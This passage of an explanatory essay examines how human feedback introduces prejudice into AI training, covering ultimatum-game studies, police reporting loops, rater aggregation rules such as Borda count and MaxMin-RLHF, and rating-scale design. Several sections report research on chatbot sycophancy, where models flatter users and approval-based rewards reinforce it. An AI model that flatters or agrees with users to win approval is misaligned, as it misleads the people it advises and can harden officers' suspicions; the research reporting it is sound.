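People can also change their behaviour on purpose because a system is learning from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The study included five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who knew that their choices would train an AI changed how they played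 to teach it to make fair offers, even if they would not benefit.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper, describes a similar experiment in which participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. The 110 people who believed they were training an AI rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the 103 people in the control group, and the two groups treated higher offers alike. The test statistic implies a difference of roughly 0.36 standard deviations. Participants received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam on every round, and feeling watched may have made some of them stricter.

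In the 2024 study, participants played again after learning that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one kept their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that this behaviour had become a habit.

When people know what their feedback is for, it therefore partly reflects what they want to teach. If 60% of people would normally accept a $3 offer but only 50% accept it while training an AI, a system that learns from them will underestimate how often people accept such offers. The stricter answers may be better data for a developer who wants to know how a machine *should* divide money. Paid raters always know they are training a system, while people who click on posts automatically are probably not thinking about it.

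Someone who is ashamed of a prejudice may suppress it when teaching a machine, and so give feedback that is fairer than their ordinary behaviour. Others may exaggerate their prejudices. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues recount that users deliberately taught it racist, sexist and antisemitic language, and that Microsoft had to close the account within 16 hours. A developer who treated either kind of feedback as a sample of ordinary behaviour would misjudge how prejudiced people were.

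### The cycle in police work

Patrol forecasts affect the data by changing where officers go. An AI tool that gives officers information about a person or an address can also change how they behave when they arrive and what they write afterwards. Dittmann, Dobson and Schweitzer's *How behavioral science interventions can disrupt the cycle of bias* describes a cycle in which a tool gives an officer biased information, the officer responds with bias to a member of the public, and the officer's incident report then amplifies the tool's bias. The University of Edinburgh's *AI biases*, which summarises the argument, adds that this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith.

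Suppose earlier reports described a man as "aggressive", so a tool warns police that he may be violent. An officer arrives expecting trouble and gives orders instead of asking questions. The man objects, and the officer records that he was "hostile". If the developer trains the next version on this report, the warning will look better founded. Yet the officer's manner may have caused the hostility, and a calmer person might have described the same behaviour as fear.

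Dittmann and colleagues propose training and nudges to encourage officers to think more deliberately, approach people with empathy and find out how those people see the situation. They also want officers to write detailed reports free of biased language. Detail could help a great deal, because a report that says "He raised his voice and asked three times why I was there" instead of "hostile" lets a later reader disagree with the officer's interpretation. A force could also record what the tool told the officer, so that a developer could give less weight to reports the warning may have influenced.

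Dittmann and colleagues propose a framework but do not test the whole cycle or their remedies. The hiring and faces experiments support the claim that biased information changes people's judgements, but they did not study police officers. Other researchers have worked with Chicago's police to evaluate a related training programme, Situational Decision-Making. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of social programmes, the training encourages officers to consider alternative interpretations of ambiguous scenes, and the evaluation looked at their use of force and discretionary arrests. Those outcomes concern how officers treat the public, but testing the rest of the cycle would require measuring how officers write their reports and what a system learns from those reports.

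### An assistant that agrees with the officer

In this example the warning came from the tool, but with a chatbot the suspicion can start with the officer. Suppose an officer writes that a driver seemed nervous and asks whether that is suspicious. The chatbot could agree and list other signs of drug trafficking, or it could point out that innocent people are often nervous when police stop them. If officers give the first reply a thumbs up more often, and the developer uses their approval as the reward, training will make such replies more common. The reward would not depend on whether the driver was carrying drugs. The officer might then treat the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion and cite it as a reason for a search.

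Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Researchers have observed it in personal advice, but claims about its role in police work seem so far to rest only on argument. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship and more eager to use the model again. That eagerness gives developers a reason to keep the sycophancy if they reward models for users' approval.

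In the experiment where 800 people talked to a live chatbot, the researchers compared two extremes. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. The comparison shows that the chatbot's attitude matters, but it can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot at all.

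### Sycophantic advice that narrowed disagreement

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared decisions made with and without a chatbot. They recruited 1,510 people in the United States, each of whom made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions after talking for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, some after talking with one instructed to be more sycophantic, and the rest without a chatbot.

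The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between the final choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, from about 1.03 without a chatbot. The more sycophantic version, in which 77% of considerations were supportive, left the gap about the same as with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% had predicted that an ordinary sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

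Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the rest of the reply. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users, as one would expect if experience teaches users to discount flattery.

Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly *less* useful and enjoyable, which weakens the argument that rewarding approval will make assistants ever more sycophantic. These ratings are compatible with the finding that people were keener to return to a sycophantic model. In that comparison, people who used the other model were told they were in the wrong, whereas here both chatbots were agreeable. Users may want only a certain amount of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and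 found that all were sycophantic, but that sycophancy had not increased since 2024.

These results make it less likely that an assistant would simply reinforce officers' suspicions, but they don't rule it out. A chatbot has information about investing that a user may have overlooked, but its only information about a driver at the roadside may be what the officer has typed, so the officer would have less to learn from its reply. Conlon and Schwardmann also warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects when the subject is closer to people's identities.

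Their main measure would also miss a prejudice that everyone shares. The chatbot moved people who leaned one way by 0.11 standard deviations and people who leaned the other way by 0.10 in the opposite direction, so if the two groups were equal in size, the average choice hardly changed. Suppose half of a force's officers rate Black drivers' risk ten points too high and the other half rate it twenty points too high. An assistant that moved both halves to fifteen points too high would reduce their disagreement without changing the average prejudice. Researchers could detect this shared prejudice by giving officers descriptions of traffic stops that differ only in the driver's race, and comparing their suspicions with and without the assistant.

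## Choosing a diverse group of raters and combining their judgements

Averaging cannot remove a prejudice that all the raters share, so the obvious remedy is to recruit people who don't share it. The developer must also choose a rule for combining their judgements into one training signal, a step called aggregation. The wrong rule can cancel most of the benefit of recruiting a diverse group.

Suppose some of a chatbot's answers contain an insult that only people from a certain minority recognise. For each answer, the developer draws three raters at random from a large pool, and flags the answer as harmful if at least two of them object. If *p* is the minority's share of the pool, the chance of flagging an insulting answer is

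3p²(1 − p) + p³

The table compares this rule with one that flags an answer whenever anybody objects.

| Minority share of the pool | At least two of three object | At least one of three objects |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 15% | 6% | 39% |
| 30% | 22% | 66% |

A developer who raises the minority's share from 5% to 30% will still miss nearly 80% of the insults under majority voting. Larger panels make this worse. With nine raters and the same 30% share, a majority objects only 10% of the time, because a larger panel resembles the pool more closely and most of the pool sees nothing wrong.

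Acting on a single objection catches far more insults but also causes false alarms. If each rater mistakenly objects to 5% of harmless answers, the single-objection rule flags 14% of them, while majority voting flags 0.7%. Such mistakes are common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, cites a finding that people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. It also warns that majority voting works poorly when the true experts may be outnumbered.

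### The voting rule inside preference training

In RLHF, fitting one reward model to many people's comparisons has an effect similar to holding a vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference training ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

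Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so its average win rate is 60%. Answer B wins only 40% of its comparisons with A but all of its comparisons with C, so its average is 70%. The reward model will therefore score B highest, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. If the developer had never included C, A would have won. The result depends on which answers the developer includes as well as on who the raters are.

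Raters can exploit this. If the 60% who prefer A pretend to like B least, B's average falls to 40% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes Median-of-MLEs, a recently proposed learning method that leaves raters little to gain from misreporting.

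The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs from a fixed list of answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that a chatbot has a vast number of possible answers and that the model changes while developers collect the data. The exact ranking may therefore differ in practice, but the theorem still shows that pooling comparisons is not neutral.

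### A mild majority against a strong minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The low-income users may be unable to afford college without this information.

Suppose 80% of users prefer other content by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 20% prefer the grant information by 0.9. Including the grant information makes users better off by 0.1 on average. But if everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, answers that include it lose 80% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns a penalty of about 1.39 points for mentioning the grant. This happens because the comparisons record which answer each user prefers but not how much the difference matters to them.

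Raters who choose less consistently reveal a little more about how strong their preferences are. If the students choose according to the standard formula, with the reliability parameter β set to 1, those with a mild preference will choose almost at random, and the grant information will win 52% of the time. If β is 10, it will win only 42% of the time. In this case, more consistent raters would make the chatbot worse for the low-income students.

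Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe a limit on how well any training method can cope with this. They measure distortion, which is the average satisfaction that the best fixed mix of answers would give, divided by the satisfaction that the trained system gives. Building on a proof by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, they show that with one comparison per person and no useful information about who the users are, no method can guarantee a distortion below

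(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 5 when β is 10. So in the worst case, users who choose very consistently could get about a fifth of the satisfaction they might have had.

### Learning a range of scores

To detect such conflicts, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, the model learns an average score μ and a spread σ for each answer, and predicts that

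P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal curve. If A leads by one point and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that A will win 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, it predicts 64%. A wide spread is a sign that something missing from the data, perhaps the raters' identity, is affecting their choices.

They tested the method on a public dataset in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The model was not told which instruction applied to each comparison. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness comparisons and 77% when it learned only from the harmlessness ones. When it learned from both, the figure fell to 53%, which revealed the conflict between the two instructions.

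The ranges also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. When Siththaranjan and colleagues used another version of the new method and ranked answers by the low end of their ranges, the figure fell to 13%, and the model was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. The figure was 32% when they ranked by the average, so the improvement came from using the low end.

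Pessimism could do harm if raters disagree because of prejudice. Suppose 5% of raters detest any answer that recommends a Black candidate. The low end of that answer's range will reflect their opinion, and a pessimistic system will avoid the answer. The developer can see from a wide range that people disagree, but somebody still has to find out who disagrees and why.

### Predicting each rater and choosing a jury

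A developer can train a model to predict each rater's judgements separately and decide later how to combine the predictions, instead of merging the judgements before training. The simplest design gives every rater a separate output on top of a shared model. This design needs many labels from each person, but crowdsourced datasets often have thousands of raters who each labelled about 20 items. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) found in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that it predicted individual labels less well than models that learned from raters' backgrounds.

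In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) borrowed a method from systems that recommend films. They used 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Their model combines the comment's text, the rater's demographic groups, and a set of numbers learned for that rater. It can therefore use similar people's ratings of similar comments to predict how someone would rate a comment they have never seen.

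The person running the system then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four racial groups. The software repeatedly draws juries of real raters who fit this description, predicts the score each rater would give the comment, and averages the scores within each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages, taken over 100 juries in the tests. The makeup can also depend on the comment, with more women on the jury when the subject is women's rights.

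An ordinary model, which made one prediction per comment, missed individual raters' ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about each individual reduced it to 0.61. The error fell most for Black raters, from an average of 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The share of non-White members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times the share in the original dataset. Using these juries changed about 14% of the ordinary model's verdicts, mostly on comments that divided the raters more than usual. This shows that the choice of jury affects the verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better.

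A developer who uses this method has to collect and store sensitive information, such as raters' sexual orientation, which an attacker might recover. Small groups may be missing from the data, and the software cannot form a jury from people who are not in it. Unlike a real jury, the simulated one does not deliberate, so its verdict cannot reflect how discussion might have changed the jurors' judgements.

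### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different rule, inspired by the egalitarian principle that a society should do as well as it can for its worst-off members. The method first groups raters by their choices, without knowing their backgrounds. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. At each step of the final training, it adjusts the language model to raise whichever group's reward is lowest.

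They first tested a single reward model on two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, the model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the larger group and 42% for the smaller one, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often an AI judge, applying each group's preferences, chose the trained chatbot's answers over the original chatbot's.

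| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups equal | 56% | 52% |
| One reward model, first group ten times as large | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 58% | 60% |

The second group also did better under MaxMin-RLHF in two other pairs of groups. However, the test used only 50 questions, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results. Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the MaxMin reward models on groups of equal size, so the top row, which shows a smaller gain, is the fairer comparison.

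*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested what happens when the worst-off group is also small. It repeated an experiment in which most raters want positive film reviews and a minority wants short ones. With MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups fared similarly only once the minority made up about 20% of the raters, because each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons. The paper's own method uses all the data to learn the features that everyone's choices have in common, and uses each group's data only to weight those features. It raised win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF, but it depends on the groups having something in common.

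Deciding who is worst off is also a problem. Adding a constant to every score in a reward model changes none of its predictions, so scores from separately trained models have no common zero. Suppose one answer scores 9 with the majority and 2 with the minority, and another scores 7 and 6. MaxMin picks the second answer, because its lower score is 6 instead of 2. If the minority's scores were all six points higher, the first answer would score 9 and 8 and the second 7 and 12, so MaxMin would pick the first, even though the minority's choices would be the same. A developer has to set a common zero, perhaps by giving a standard reply the same score in every group.

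*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared several less extreme rules and got the most even results from one that gives more weight to groups the model has served poorly so far. The test used a small model and multiple-choice survey questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that MaxMin-RLHF and similar alternatives make the aggregation rule more explicit, but that some of their links to voting theory are unsettled.

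A chatbot can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving different people different answers. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that does this for overlapping groups and tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that treated everyone alike. This works for coffee because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else. A job applicant, however, gets a single decision from the employer, and tailoring advice to a prejudiced employer's taste does nothing to help the applicant.

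### How much does a rater's group reveal?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that people's backgrounds are weak predictors of their individual judgements, although quotas, juries chosen by race and sex, and many forms of tailoring all assume some link between the two. In three datasets of offensiveness ratings, no single characteristic, such as age or race, explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people rating the same text. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

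Giving language models information about raters' backgrounds hardly improved their predictions of individual judgements, but it did improve predictions of the average judgement of a group or a whole population. Wang and colleagues explain that individual quirks, like other random errors, largely cancel out in an average. A developer can therefore use demographic data to check whether the pool of raters leans one way, but not to predict how a particular Black or conservative rater will judge something.

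Zhang and Çöltekin reached a more favourable conclusion by combining six or more characteristics of each rater. On a hate speech dataset, their best model scored 0.73 for predicting individual labels, compared with 0.61 for the design with a separate output for each rater. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. But they tested the model on new texts labelled mostly by raters it had already learned from. A profile with so many details may fit only one or two people, so the model could partly have been recognising individuals. Testing it on new raters would show how much it had learned about groups.

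In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested the shortcut of telling a language model to answer as a member of a group. They compared 23 models' ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy with those of real raters. Without a demographic profile, the models tuned to follow instructions matched White and college-educated raters most closely. Telling these models to answer as a Black person made them match Black raters less well, especially on offensiveness.

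The models exaggerated a real difference. Black raters scored texts as 0.05 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but giving the models a Black rater's profile raised their scores by 0.08. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling a model to answer as a woman raised its scores by 0.04. Profiles did help models that had not been instruction-tuned. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that such prompts are no substitute for recruiting people from the groups concerned.

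Real members of a group may not agree either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as a sign of solidarity. They asked 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge posts containing a slur against their own community. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women, all close to chance level. Interviews with the annotators suggested that some of the disagreement came from their different personal histories.

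The annotators were few, came from professional networks in AI and had no training for the task, and many posts gave little indication of who had written them. Better instructions and more context might have raised agreement. Even so, the results are a reason not to hire one or two people from a community and assume that their answers represent the whole community's view.

These findings also weaken the case for quotas in the panel example, which assumed that every minority rater recognises the insult. Suppose only 60% of minority raters do, along with 10% of everyone else. If a quota reserves 30% of the pool for minority raters, only a quarter of the pool will recognise the insult, and panels that decide by majority vote will catch it in 16% of cases. If the developer instead tests applicants on known examples and hires a pool in which 70% recognise such insults, the panels will catch 78%.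 Members of the minority would still need to help choose the examples, since most other people would not know which answers were insulting.

### Should prejudiced raters count?

Raters who represent the public will also share its prejudices. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that if someone selects racist jurors, "the resulting model will be racist". The worst-off rule could also favour racist raters. If they form their own group, they may get the lowest reward from a chatbot that treats everyone fairly, and MaxMin training would then adjust the chatbot to please them. Giving more weight to strong feelings would help the students who need the Pell Grant, but also people who hate strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

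Giving everyone an equal say is easiest to defend when everyone bears the consequences, as with a chatbot's tone or the length of its answers. It is harder to defend when some people are judging how others should be treated, since a preference for rejecting Muslim applicants, for example, mainly affects the applicants.

Giving more weight to the people affected addresses this, and ten of the 16 moderators who designed juries gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. But a decision may affect several groups at once. Removing a post affects the person who wrote it as well as the people it insults, and members of one targeted group may be prejudiced against another.

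Giving more weight to expert raters' judgements suits questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a symptom needs urgent treatment. It is less reliable for deciding who deserves an opportunity. The selectors at St George's were experienced, but they were also prejudiced, and the program copied their prejudice. A developer should therefore measure expertise by results, such as how often a rater's past judgements proved right, and check those results separately for each group.

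None of these weightings is guaranteed to eliminate prejudice. In the earlier hiring example, a quarter of the raters always reject the minority candidate, which produces a penalty of 0.51 points. Suppose a fifth of the raters belong to the minority and none of those minority raters is prejudiced. If the developer gives them half of the total weight, the penalty falls to 0.32, but a system that always gives the higher-scoring answer will still recommend the majority candidate every time.

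### Limits that raters cannot outvote

The alternative is to fix some outcomes so that no vote can change them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should not align AI with aggregated human preferences. They propose training it to be competent, within fixed constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Different people's values would still shape its style and the many choices these constraints allow. They argue that developers already refuse to copy some common human preferences, such as preferring flattery to correction. They also reject negotiating the constraints among everyone concerned, because people who hold harmful values could use the negotiation to get those values approved.

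Kazeev and Phan's constraints do not include a rule against discrimination. Lawfulness would rule out discrimination where the law forbids it, but not where the law permits or requires it. They treat unjust laws as a separate problem, and by "the rule of law" they mean mainly that rules are predictable and apply uniformly. A developer who wants to prevent discrimination everywhere must therefore add a rule against it and justify that rule separately.

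The strongest objections to such a limit are that a few developers would impose their values on everyone else and that any limit reflects a particular culture. Both objections are more convincing when the limit is vague or covers contested questions, such as which jokes about religion are acceptable. They are less convincing against a narrow rule that a system must not recommend one of two equally qualified applicants more often because of race. In many countries, elected legislatures have already made such rules for employers. St George's had to follow one regardless of how its selectors would have voted.

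A developer can apply this rule after combining the raters' judgements. The name-swapping test for AI judges also works on the finished system, and the developer can retrain or withhold the system if swapping the names changes its recommendations. Raters' preferences would still determine how the system explains its recommendations, how long its answers are and how cautious it sounds.

Excluding prejudiced raters altogether is harder, because a single choice between equal candidates can't show whether a rater is prejudiced. Suppose the developer mixes 40 such choices into a rater's other tasks. A fair rater has only about a one in a thousand chance of picking the candidate from the majority group 30 or more times, so a score that high is good evidence of prejudice. But a rater who picks the majority candidate 70% of the time would average 28 and usually score below 30. A rater who scores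 30 or more may still be a good judge of recipes or computer code, so the developer could discard only that person's comparisons of job applicants.

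## Scales, written reasons and interviews as forms of feedback

Hidden test choices reveal a rater's prejudice only after dozens of answers. A developer could instead ask raters for their reasons, or have them give a different kind of answer. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and argue that choosing between two outputs, the usual method for language models, is a very limited way to give feedback. They also note that people can say more in forms such as comments and demonstrations, but that a training algorithm needs feedback it can convert into a reward.

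A single score doesn't show the rater's reason for giving it. Suppose a chatbot writes that "most illegals are hard-working". One rater gives it 2 out of 5 because the word "illegals" is insulting, and another gives it 2 because they dislike immigrants and object to the praise. A model trained on those scores may learn to avoid the insult, the praise or the whole subject.

### From five stars to thumbs up

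Less detailed feedback can sometimes contain less prejudice. Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025) studied a home-services platform in the United States and Canada that replaced its five-star ratings with thumbs up or thumbs down. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' summary, says the change was sudden and unannounced. Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* reports that the researchers analysed 100,759 completed jobs and nearly 70,000 customer ratings.

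Under the five-star system, non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the platform switched to a thumbs up or down, both groups received a thumbs up about 95% of the time, according to a research brief from the Institute for Gender and the Economy, and the pay gap disappeared. Rice Business specifies that the gap disappeared for new workers. Old star ratings may still have affected existing workers.

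Botelho and colleagues suggest that a five-star scale lets customers mark a worker down slightly while still thinking of the rating as good. But about 85% of ratings were five stars, so four stars counted as a low score. With only two options, a customer who wants to mark down a good worker has to call the work bad.

Some of the gap would have closed even if customers had been as prejudiced as before. Suppose the quality customers perceive follows a bell curve, and prejudice lowers it by 0.15 standard deviations for non-white workers. If white workers get fewer than five stars in 15% of jobs, non-white workers will get fewer than five in 18.8%. If white workers get a thumbs down in 5% of jobs, non-white workers will get one in 6.7%. The gap shrinks from 3.8 percentage points to 1.7 because fewer jobs lie near the line between good and bad than near the line between four stars and five.

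The researchers' online experiments suggest that the change also affected how people judged. Participants rated equally good work by people of different races. On the five-star scale, those reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings. This tendency was weaker with thumbs up or down. It also weakened when the researchers kept the five stars but told participants to consider only whether the work was good or bad. In the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, Katherine DeCelles, one of the researchers, calls this the most interesting discovery.

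The platform data alone would be weaker evidence, because every customer changed scale at once and something else could have changed at the same time. All the workers in the study were men. The problem is not limited to this platform, since Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes evidence that diners at an American restaurant chain may discriminate by race and gender.

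Changing a rating scale can affect the gap between men's and women's ratings even if the new scale still has many steps. Times Higher Education's *'Perfect 10' wariness reveals gender bias in student evaluations* reports that a North American university replaced its 10-point teaching evaluations with 6-point ones. In the four most male-dominated subject areas, men received the top score in 31.4% of ratings on the old scale and women in 19.5%. On the new scale, the figures were 41.2% for men and 41.7% for women. In a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *What the hell?* (2019), Rivera and Tilcsik, who studied the change, attribute the old gap to the stereotypes that people attach to particular numbers. Students may have associated a "perfect 10" with brilliance, and brilliance with men, whereas a six has no such associations.

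### When more detail helps

Ali and colleagues found the reverse in their language model experiment, where a five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than a two-point one. But they made the two-point scores by merging five-point answers, so the coarser scale could not change how raters judged, whereas using thumbs up or down seems to have changed how customers judged.

A detailed scale is also more useful for training than for deciding who did an acceptable job. DPO, the algorithm in that comparison, learns from pairs in which one answer scored higher than the other. If raters use all five scores equally often, two randomly chosen answers will tie 20% of the time. With two scores used equally often, they will tie 50% of the time, and if 95% of answers get a thumbs up, about 90%. A developer who trained a model on the home-services platform's new ratings would therefore have few useful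 pairs.

Having only two options doesn't by itself protect against prejudice. The usual comparison in RLHF has two options, but it forces raters to pick a winner even when the candidates are equal, so a slight prejudice can decide the result. If the same raters judged each recommendation separately as good or bad, they could call both good. Botelho and colleagues suggest asking several well-defined yes-or-no questions to keep the detail of star ratings without returning to them. A developer can also ask such questions about people's written explanations.

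### Respect in Los Angeles traffic stops

In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) collected scores and written reasons from people with different experiences of the police. They used body-camera footage of about 1,000 sampled stops, recorded by Los Angeles officers between September 2021 and September 2022.

The researchers began with fieldwork to find out what people regard as respectful. They surveyed more than 2,000 residents, held interviews and focus groups with officers and members of the public, read police training manuals and rode along with officers. People often wanted different things from the same behaviour, and their experience of the justice system seemed to influence what they wanted. The researchers therefore recruited three groups of raters:

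- five people with law enforcement experience, who made 300 annotations
- two people who had been arrested or imprisoned, who made 190
- 20 other residents, who made 872.

One to four people annotated each video in this part of the project. They scored the officer and the driver separately, from 1 (very disrespectful) to 5 (very respectful), and wrote a short explanation of each score.

Both smaller groups scored officers as more respectful than the other residents did, by 0.53 points for police-affiliated raters and 0.55 for those with an arrest or prison record. Police-affiliated raters also scored drivers 0.84 points higher than the other residents, while the two raters with a record showed no clear difference. A developer who had recruited former prisoners to balance former police officers would have got two groups that both scored officers higher.

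Two people are too few to show how former prisoners in general judge the police. Suppose raters' personal tendencies to score high or low have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The difference between the average of two raters and the average of 20 would then have a standard error of about 0.30 points, so a gap of 0.55 could be due to chance. Having the same two people rate hundreds more stops would not help. They may also have been unusual, since all the work took place at police headquarters, and people who distrust the police might not want to work there.

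The raters' race, gender and age had no significant effect on their scores. But a study with 27 raters could easily miss a moderate effect, so this result is no reason to stop checking for differences between demographic groups.

### Turning explanations into training data

To compare explanations, Golazizian and colleagues wrote a rubric, a fixed list of things a rater might mention. They based it on their fieldwork, the training manuals and research on procedural justice, or whether people feel an authority has treated them fairly. The rubric covers emotions, professionalism and communication, such as whether an officer shows empathy or raises their voice, begins with a greeting or an order, and explains the reason for the stop or interrupts the driver. It also covers circumstances such as threats or loud traffic.

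A language model, Llama-3-70B, read each explanation and answered yes or no for every item on the list. The researchers could then measure how well a model's explanation matched the rater's own. Suppose a rater mentions a greeting, an explanation and an interruption, and the model mentions the greeting, the explanation, warmth and empathy. Half of the model's points match the rater's (precision), and the model has found two-thirds of the rater's points (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.57. The study used a version of this measure that averages over the rubric.

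The researchers used these comparisons to build preference data in four steps:

1. A model received the transcript of a stop and a description of the rater, including their group, age, race and gender. It wrote the score and explanation it expected that rater to give.
2. The researchers rejected explanations with precision or recall below 0.5. They also rejected those that credited someone with warmth or empathy the rater had not mentioned, because models tended to be too positive.
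3. Another model paraphrased each rater's real explanation three times. The real explanation and its paraphrases became the preferred answers.
4. The researchers paired each preferred answer with up to five rejected ones.

This produced 10,612 pairs. Golazizian and colleagues first trained a language model with seven billion parameters to imitate the raters' scores and explanations, then used DPO to train it on the pairs. The table shows how well the model predicted raters' judgements of officers in stops that were not in the training data. The error is the average distance, in points, between the predicted score and the rater's score.

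| Raters | Match with reasons (F1), imitation only | Match with reasons (F1), after DPO | Error in score, imitation only | Error in score, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest or prison record (2) | 78.0% | 80.4% | 0.35 | At least 0.35 |
| Police-affiliated (5) | 60.0% | 60.8% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Other residents (20) | 64.0% | 66.4% | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The extra training slightly improved the match with raters' reasons in every group, but made the predicted scores less accurate for the largest group. For judgements of drivers, the match rose from 68.1% to 69.9% overall. Predictions of police-affiliated raters' judgements of drivers improved most with a simpler kind of preference data, which paired each rater's real answer with other raters' answers about the same stop. With that method, the match rose from 73% to 76% and the error fell from 0.50 points to 0.46.

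Golazizian and colleagues stress that the model improved most for people with an arrest or prison record. However, there were only two such people, and the test set held only a tenth of the stops, so it probably contained about 20 of their annotations. Their scores for officers were also easier to predict because they varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.63 points against 1.00 for the police-affiliated raters. Even a model that always guessed each group's average would have made smaller errors for these two.

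The raters annotated videos, but the model received only transcripts. If a rater writes that the officer smiled, the transcript may contain nothing to support it. Training can then teach the model which reasons a certain kind of rater tends to give, whether or not those reasons apply to the stop.

### Can an explanation reveal a prejudice?

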